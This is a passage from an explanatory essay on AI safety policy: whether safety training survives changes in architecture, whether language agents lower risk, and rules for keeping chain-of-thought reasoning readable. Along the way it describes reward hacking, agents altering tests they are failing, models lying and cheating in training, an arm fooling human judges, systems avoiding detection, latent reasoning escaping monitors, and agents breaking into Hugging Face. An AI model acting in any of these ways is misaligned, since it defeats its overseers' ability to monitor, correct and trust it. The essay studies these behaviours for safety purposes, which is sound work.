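The Huawei comparison includes a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which relies mostly on linear attention. Its reasoning version was among the three safest of the 32 models, along with two open models from OpenAI. This ranking shows that the design is no great obstacle to safety training. It doesn't show that linear attention makes a model safer, because Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-Next more carefully than other companies trained their models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found large differences in safety among reasoning models that are all transformers, so how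 developers train a model can evidently matter a great deal even when the architecture stays the same.

Looped transformers should be as easy to train on preferences as ordinary ones, because they still assign a probability to each token. The good behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped model, is consistent with this. Latent reasoning would cause trouble for the narrower group of methods that train a model to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought or check this reasoning afterwards.

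### Are language-model agents especially safe?

A separate claim is that language models are an unusually favourable paradigm, so leaving them would be a loss even if every alignment and safety-testing method transferred.

Paul Christiano made a version of this claim in 2023 about agents such as AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and carry out the steps toward a goal. Each call handles a task that people can understand, and the parts communicate in text. Christiano argued that at any given level of ability, such an agent is safer than a single larger model. People can see what it is doing and intervene at many points. It chooses steps that a person would approve of, so its developers don't need a numerical measure of success that it might learn to exploit. It can also use a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to be deceiving its developers.

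He was more cautious about speeding up work on such agents. He guessed that bringing progress forward by a day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, when AI was more powerful, as in 2023. On those figures the gain and the loss cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1), so any advantage has to come from the agents being safer. His tentative guess was that faster progress on agents would be good overall, but he strongly discouraged people from pursuing it for the sake of safety.

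An objection in the comments was that developers would go on to train the whole agent by reinforcement learning on task completion, which would make the text passing between its parts less transparent. Christiano partly anticipated this in his essay. He did not expect the same benefits from systems trained end to end, so the disagreement was mostly about what companies would build.

The objection has held up better on that point. Companies now train their agents heavily by reinforcement learning. Christiano had thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking, or earning rewards in ways the developers did not intend. According to *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted by mid-2025 to using faulty training environments in which models succeeded by lying and cheating.

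### A tenfold reduction in risk?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini put a number on the advantage. In an essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI by about an order of magnitude. They started from four probabilities that Carlsmith had given in 2021, each assuming that AI with general abilities arrives and that the earlier statements are true:

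- Safe systems are much harder to build than equally able systems that seek power (40%).
- Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power (65%).
- They go on to disempower humanity permanently (40%).
- This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these three probabilities gives a risk of about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents greatly reduce the first and third and moderately reduce the second. If the first and third fell to 15% and the second to 50%, for example, the risk would be about 1.1%.

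They based their idea of a language agent on characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character kept a written record of what it observed, and GPT-3.5 picked out the important memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One character decided to run for local office and spent the day asking the others for their votes. Anyone could read a character's record and plan to find out what it wanted and why it acted as it did.

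Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted language agents with agents that learn their goals from rewards. One agent, rewarded for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, learned to turn the brick over instead of stacking it on a blue one. Another, trained to collect apples in a game while avoiding monsters, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. A language agent can avoid both errors if its goal is a sentence it understands, such as "stack the red brick on the blue one".

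This depends on the written goal determining the agent's behavior. That was a reasonable assumption for Smallville, because GPT-3.5 had not been trained to succeed as a villager. The agents of 2026 still receive their goals in plain language, and many keep written notes. But reinforcement learning has also rewarded the underlying model for completing tasks, which can give it tendencies that aren't recorded in those goals or notes. For example, an agent might understand the instruction to fix a program and still alter the tests that the program is failing. Training the model this way can therefore reintroduce reward misspecification, the problem that language agents were supposed to avoid.

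The argument also assumes that the important reasoning is in the files. But a model like Astra can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so an agent built on it could make a short plan that nobody could read. A project lasting several days would still require written notes, so much of the original argument still applies to such projects.

These changes weaken the numerical claim considerably. If reinforcement learning meant that the first probability fell only to 30% and the third did not fall, with the second still at 50%, the risk would be 5.7%. Language agents would then reduce the risk by a little under half instead of nine-tenths. These figures are illustrative, but the tenfold reduction needs large drops in at least two of the probabilities, and training agents by reinforcement learning puts both drops in doubt.

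### Byrnes on imitation and reward

Byrnes also thinks that the language models of mid-2025 were mostly well behaved because of pretraining, and that how people assemble them into agents has little to do with it. Pretraining makes a model do what people do in its training text, which he calls the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". People who write kindly are seldom hiding a plan to betray the reader, so a model that imitates them probably isn't hiding one either.

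To show how much of a model's ability comes from imitation, he offers made-up odds that a model will correctly prove something difficult: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, but the small remainder can still change behaviour a lot. The last step, from 1% to 30%, makes the proof 30 times as likely, and the same training could increase the odds of a dishonest shortcut just as much.

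Byrnes accepts this, and expects reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to make models more competent but less well behaved. He thinks developers can reduce how much good behaviour is lost for each gain in competence, but perhaps never to zero. He therefore does not recommend relying on language models as the safe route to very powerful AI. If they ever become that powerful, he thinks it will be because reinforcement learning has replaced most of the influence of human text that made them safe.

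A brain-like system would not have that influence at all. Byrnes expects it to be more like MuZero than like a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games by planning with its own model of the game. In his example, someone with no social instincts sees a man queueing for ice cream and learns that queueing is a way to get it, but gains no wish to queue or to fit in with other people. A brain-like system would likewise treat what it learned about people as facts to use in pursuing whatever its reward function had taught it to want.

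This is why he doubts that preference training would work on such a system. In a language model, preference training selects gently among behaviours that pretraining has already produced, and developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. In a brain-like system, reinforcement learning would have to create all of the behaviour. Under such strong training, the system would also find any gap between what the judges want and what they can detect, so it might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid doing harm.

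Byrnes expects oversight to be difficult too. A brain-like system would keep changing its weights as it worked, so it would no longer be quite the same system that was tested for safety. Some researchers hope to have weaker, trusted AI systems check a sample of a stronger system's decisions. Byrnes replies that if the stronger system has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor that looks at one decision in a thousand will not know enough to judge it.

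Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments. He thinks that preference training, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI would transfer fairly directly, because MuZero and language models are both products of machine learning. He also expects that if a MuZero-like approach succeeds, developers will probably reach it gradually, with language models as components. That would matter because a system containing a language model could understand written principles from the start and would inherit some of the imitation that Byrnes values. A system that learned everything from rewards would have neither advantage.

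### Failed or untested?

Hand-written reward functions, one of the methods in this dispute, have failed many times in simple agents. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that received points for hitting targets kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished the race. Preference training, another of the disputed methods, has a mixed record. It can teach an agent a task that nobody knows how to write a reward for, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball and instead held its arm between the ball and the camera, so that the human judges thought it had succeeded. This is a small example of the failure Byrnes predicts, in an agent far too simple to have planned a deception.

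Nobody has been able to check his other predictions, because no brain-like system that learns continuously exists yet. We don't know how quickly a safety test of such a system would go out of date, or whether a weaker AI could supervise it. His arguments give good reason to doubt that safety tests and supervision by a weaker AI would work, but they are not measurements like the refusal rates for LLaDA and Dream.

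Byrnes's remedy is also untested. He thinks the human brain produces compassion and respect for norms through a reward function equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and that researchers might work out that function and write something similar for an AI. This work can begin before anyone has built the system it is meant for, unlike most alignment training on language models, because it draws on neuroscience.

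## Can a rule keep research on readable systems?

Byrnes recommends preparing for brain-like AI. Governments and companies could also try to influence which kind of AI people build first, for example through rules designed to favour readable systems.

### Changing the order of inventions

The general strategy is called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety.

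Bostrom has also conjectured that people will eventually acquire every important ability that technology can provide, unless research more or less stops. If so, a ban on a dangerous technology can only delay it, but the delay is useful if a protective technology arrives in the meantime. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines in *Differential Technology Development*. If people had invented them before crossing oceans, European ships might not have brought such deadly epidemics to the Americas.

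Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. They recommend looking for technologies that reduce the risk from other technologies, and changing the timing of development so that the risk-reducing ones come early. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains that such a technology may make a dangerous one safer, protect people from it, or replace it. For example, carbon capture makes a coal plant less harmful, while solar power replaces the plant. In AI, a tool that translates vectors into sentences would make a model that reasons in vectors safer, while a model that reasons in words could replace it.

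The usual objection is that nobody can reliably predict which technology will be safer. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber.

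Sandberg accepts that such predictions often fail, but thinks they are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. The danger of latent reasoning comes from its defining feature, so there is a fairly good case for preferring written reasoning in models of equal ability. The case for ranking whole paradigms is much weaker. Sandberg warns that general-purpose technologies are particularly hard to judge because they have so many indirect effects.

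Sandberg finds that past bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority made the decision. American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s largely because anyone could copy the code. Latent reasoning shares some features with the technologies that were banned successfully and some with encryption. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but several companies want the efficiency that latent reasoning offers, and converting a finished model to use it may take little computing power. However, Sandberg notes that research and commercial products are easier to restrict than the underlying technology, because most scientists and businesses obey the law.

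The risk of a release also grows with the number of companies. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that latent reasoning is safe enough to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic makes it easier to speed up a safer technology, since one willing funder may be enough.

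### What does readability cost?

A company that keeps its models readable may face a monitorability tax, the extra cost of reaching a given level of ability with a system that people can still monitor. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Delaney, Guest and Araujo weigh this cost to the developer against the benefit to society.

OpenAI measured one form of the tax in 2025. Its researchers trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same math, science and programming problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared the monitorability of models that solved about the same share of problems. A company could get similar ability and a more informative chain of thought by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large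 model at low effort. A likely explanation is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

To do this, the company would have to use more computing power per answer and sometimes accept slightly lower ability. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern, so chance may account for some of the result. The comparison also left out how long users would have to wait. All the models reasoned in text, so the experiment doesn't show what a company would lose by giving up latent reasoning.

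Nobody can measure that loss until a latent model outperforms the best models that reason in words. Delaney, Guest and Araujo informally polled a mixed group of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient as reasoning in words by the time AI has human-level general abilities, but the answers varied hugely. One of the three who ran the poll suggested that if the advantage was more than about threefold, companies would probably adopt latent reasoning whatever anyone did.

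Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a threefold advantage equals about 13 months of progress (8 × log₂ 3) and a tenfold advantage about 27. A company that kept using readable reasoning while its rivals switched would be that far behind them with the same chips.

Research might lower the extra cost of readable models. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete, but according to Sandberg the price of a module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. If readable models became cheaper at that rate and latent ones didn't, five doublings would remove a threefold cost disadvantage (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But latent models would probably improve too, and nobody has found a similar trend for readable ones.

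A more specific proposal comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They and two colleagues add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about what the model then does. They measure this as mutual information,

I = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading the chain of thought. If a model is equally likely to accept or refuse a request, H(Y) is one bit. A chain of thought that makes the decision certain has a mutual information of 1, and one with no bearing on the decision has a mutual information of 0.

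The extra training improved monitorability in three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose chains of thought were still informative. This is encouraging for models that reason in text, but the method works by improving an existing chain of thought, so it would do little for a model that hardly writes one.

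### Who would make companies pay?

Delaney and colleagues describe the choice as a coordination problem. Every company might prefer that all companies keep readable reasoning, but none wants to bear the tax alone. The researchers consider three solutions, and the right one depends mostly on the size of the tax.

If the tax is small, companies could agree among themselves to keep their models' reasoning readable. If it is too large for that, a government could require readable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or buy only from companies whose models meet a standard. Purchasing is the weaker tool, since a government that provides 5% of a company's revenue cannot easily persuade it to accept a cost equal to 10% of that revenue. A national law could also drive development abroad. In that case, the United States and China would need an agreement, which would be difficult but could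 serve both countries' interests. Each of these arrangements would need a way to check compliance.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that governments also have a legal reason to get involved, because AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators of such an incident need to know why an agent acted, and its actions alone often don't show this.

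Some of the IAPS recommendations would be worthwhile however large the tax is. Developers could publish the results of monitorability tests in their system cards, and governments could prepare to verify compliance before any requirements exist. Outside researchers could develop ways to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to keep the present ones fail.

### Plan A: ban the method, allow more chips

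The most ambitious plan for accepting the tax comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that forecast the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation rather than a prediction, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

During the slowdown, the two countries could ban latent reasoning and let companies use more computing power to make up for it. If latent reasoning is three times as efficient, a company that would have trained a latent model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could instead train a readable one with 9 × 10²⁵. The plan favours progress from chips over progress from algorithms, because governments can inspect and guard a data centre but cannot easily stop an algorithm from leaking to a secret project.

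This reverses the incentive that a compute cap creates, because operations become plentiful and the unreadable method loses its legal market.

One of Plan A's authors thinks being able to use safer methods matters more than the length of a slowdown. They give a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of Plan A done well, 50% after ten years of harsh, indiscriminate compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and Plan A differs from a simple cap in many ways besides its treatment of latent reasoning. But this author still thinks a crude cap is probably better than nothing, the opposite of Byrnes's conclusion.

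A critic of Plan A, citing Byrnes, objected that researchers might still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI knowledge, much as MIRI's draft treaty would forbid publishing prohibited research. Another commenter replied that Plan A already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

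In reply to the fear of a sudden breakthrough, a commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that big jumps in architecture that work with little computing power have been rare. The commenter would worry more if someone could show that Plan A would increase the effort going into finding them. Any restriction should be judged by whether it increases that effort. Plan A is less likely to do so than a cap, because law-abiding companies with plenty of chips have less need of such a breakthrough. But the plan offers less protection if a small group makes the discovery for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

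A project contributor from the organisation Lightcone prefers a variant that restricts the supply of chips and lets research on algorithms continue more slowly, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. But unless this variant also banned latent reasoning, it would again reward companies for adopting more efficient methods that people can't read.

### What if the ban collapses?

Plan A's extra chips become a danger if the agreement fails. Suppose a company is using 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train readable models when the ban ends. With the same chips and a threefold efficiency gain, it could train a latent model as capable as a readable one that took 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The company would make about 13 months of ordinary progress in the time it took to train one model. A tenfold efficiency gain would raise that to about 27 months.

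One IAPS author is undecided about preserving readable reasoning for only a few years. During that time, researchers could study AI systems while still able to follow much of their reasoning, and perhaps use those systems for safety work. But if companies then rushed to apply huge stocks of chips to newly legal architectures, AI's abilities could improve dangerously fast.

This resembles the overhang argument against a pause, and part of the same reply applies. A ban that collapses would not by itself leave AI more advanced than if companies had been free to use latent reasoning all along. But it could under Plan A if the agreement led companies to buy chips they would not otherwise have had.

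One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. As a remedy, the plan would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its new ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips so close to the other, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves at home, perhaps including chips that can run only the safer models. The two governments would need a remarkable degree of trust or fear to accept this arrangement.

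### Test the model or restrict the design?

Even a government willing to accept the drawbacks of readable systems would have to decide what to regulate. In August 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule that doesn't mention architecture. Companies would agree not to use a new model internally unless tests showed that their monitoring would catch it attempting serious sabotage. Testers would have to make a proper effort to bring out the model's abilities, and the monitors could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement instead of a full ban.

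He argues that latent reasoning matters almost entirely because it could weaken oversight. Anyone who believes better interpretability tools will make up for the loss could use the tests to prove it. Supporters and critics of latent reasoning could therefore accept the same rule. A company that failed the tests could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the problem.

Hubinger's rule would also apply to an ordinary transformer that had become hard to monitor, which a rule about architecture would miss. That matters because pretraining alone can reduce readability. Pretraining aims to lower a model's perplexity,

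perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity can reason better without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as companies make them more intelligent, although they call their measures imperfect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence linking perplexity to reasoning without a chain of thought, and asks every leading company to publish how the two are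 related in its own models. A ban on latent architectures would therefore slow the loss of readability but probably not stop it.

The main reply to Hubinger is that a company can test a finished model only after it has spent a great deal of money and many people want to release it. The tests require judgment, for instance about how hard the testers must try, and the company will press for the answer that suits it. If the model fails, changing its architecture means training it again, so the company is more likely to try a cheap repair. An architecture rule applies before training starts, when changing the design costs much less.

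Sandberg gives a military example of what can happen when people add safety late. From the 1960s the United States fitted its nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

The critic who raised the point about timing also noted that tests cover only behaviour that somebody has thought of. A chain of thought can reveal things nobody was looking for, so a model could pass every test and still be harder to understand than the one it replaced.

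Hubinger answered that it is easier to stop an architecture once there is clear evidence against it. But such evidence might come slowly. Suppose the amount of work a model can do without writing grows 1.5-fold with each generation of ordinary models and twofold with a new architecture. The difference would be a factor of 1.33 after one generation and 2.4 after three. The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra spans a factor of 2.7, so measurements that imprecise might not show the difference until the fourth generation. By then, the industry could have built its software and chips around the new design.

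Rules on AI architecture, like rules on crop breeding, can lead people to a method that falls just outside them. A company barred from passing vectors from one token to the next might loop its layers more times instead. One participant in the debate thought lawmakers could avoid this by limiting depth, because designs that allow unlimited unwritten reasoning can be defined exactly in mathematical terms. Sheffield and colleagues' measure makes such a limit possible, but somebody would still have to choose the number.

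Hubinger's critic suggested combining the two kinds of rule. Companies would agree not to train latent models and would also test the monitorability of the models they did train. They would then have to argue about test results for fewer models, and interpretability researchers would gain time. The combination makes sense because switching to Coconut-style reasoning is a single decision that a company can avoid before training, while the gradual loss of readability in transformers involves no such decision and only tests can detect it.

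However, passing the tests would not prove that a company was safe. One participant asked how anyone could rely on monitoring when both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently failed to stop serious misbehaviour by their own agents. Hubinger's critic also suggested that companies could publish their results, checked by an outside group, without any pass mark. Companies could then include tests that are informative but too rough to decide whether a company may use a model.

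### What have companies agreed to?

The industry already has a mild norm on architecture. In *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, recommended that "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight. For instance, developers might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read.

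The Forum adds that other considerations may override this advice. The condition "all else equal" also leaves open the difficult case, in which a company could save two-thirds of its computing power by choosing a less monitorable system. The norm doesn't specify how large a monitorability tax a company should accept.

OpenAI's Astra tested the norm within eight months. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the reported architecture, if real, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. That paper, a joint warning by Korbak and colleagues, also recommended that companies consider how their development decisions affect monitorability.

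*What is neuralese?* says that without regulations "with teeth", companies have no reason to stop at looping. According to the post, OpenAI replied that Astra's depth was not very high and that reading chains of thought is not a perfect or long-term solution. Both replies are compatible with the Forum's wording of the norm, so the norm is a poor guide to whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

Disclosure would at least inform outsiders. Redwood Research wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include research prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily at that stage. An outside group could check the figures without seeing the designs if it interviewed employees and staff had a way to report false claims.

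Redwood would also have companies share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts see the full results. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one was harmless, and how it balances readability against performance. Ideally, the company would also disclose roughly what share of its research staff and computing power goes to these architectures. Outsiders could then see a shift toward latent reasoning as it happened, which no current rule makes possible.

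*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a shorter list for finished models. Companies would report how natural and how faithful the chain of thought is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. Each of these has been reported by at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the list is practical, though none of the three reports all four. The paper also calls for outside researchers to have access to chains of thought. The Forum does not recommend making them public, because companies might then feel pressure to clean them up, but confidential access for testers would avoid most of that pressure.

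### One laboratory under four rules

A hypothetical example helps compare a compute cap, an architecture ban, an outcome test and a disclosure rule. A laboratory wants to build a system that would be worth $2 billion to it. A readable model would take 9 × 10²⁵ training operations and cost $900 million. A latent model would take a third as many operations, 3 × 10²⁵, and cost $300 million, but the laboratory would first have to spend $700 million developing the method.

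With no rule, the laboratory would make $1.1 billion from the readable model and $1 billion from the latent one, so it stays with readable reasoning. If a rival then publishes the method for building the latent model, the laboratory no longer has to pay to develop it. Its profit from the latent model rises to $1.7 billion, and it switches.

| Rule | Before publication: readable / latent | After publication: readable / latent |
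|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1bn / $1.0bn | $1.1bn / $1.7bn |
| Cap of 5 × 10²⁵ operations | $0.7bn / $1.0bn | $0.7bn / $1.7bn |
| Ban on latent architectures | $1.1bn / illegal | $1.1bn / illegal |
| Outcome test, 50% chance that the latent model passes | $1.1bn / $0.55bn | $1.1bn / $1.25bn |
| Disclosure | $1.1bn / $1.0bn | $1.1bn / $1.7bn |

The cap is the only one of the four that pushes the laboratory toward the latent model. It limits the readable model to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and in the table, this weaker model is assumed to cost $500 million and be worth $1.2 billion. Before the method is public, the cap makes the laboratory switch from the readable model to the latent one. Once the method is public, the laboratory would choose the latent model even without the cap, so the cap makes no difference to readability. A cap above 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no effect before or after the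 method is public.

The architecture ban keeps the laboratory on the readable model, which costs it nothing before publication and $600 million afterwards. A competitor in a country without the ban would save that money, which is why a large tax calls for an international agreement. If the same government also imposed the cap, the laboratory's profit would fall to $0.7 billion. Plan A would avoid this by letting the laboratory use the full 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A ban that lists forbidden designs might miss a brain-like agent, but one that limits depth should cover it, because such an agent could run indefinitely without producing anything people can read.

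Under the outcome test, the laboratory has to build the latent model before it knows whether it may use it. Assume that the readable model would pass, and that the laboratory would build it if the latent one failed. Before publication, the latent model's expected profit is $100 million plus $900 million times its chance of passing. That is at most $1 billion, which is less than the readable model's $1.1 billion. After publication, the latent model's expected profit is $800 million plus $900 million times its chance of passing, so the laboratory tries it if that chance is above one-third. In both cases a pass is worth $900 million more than a fail, so the laboratory would put pressure on the testers.

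Disclosure alone would not change the laboratory's choice in either case, because it does not change any of the profits. It would be most useful earlier, if the laboratory decided to spend the $700 million on developing the method. A government would learn about the work from a report on the prototypes, before anyone could publish it and while a ban would still cost the laboratory little. After publication, disclosure would keep the laboratory on the readable model only if losing customers or public trust cost it more than $600 million.
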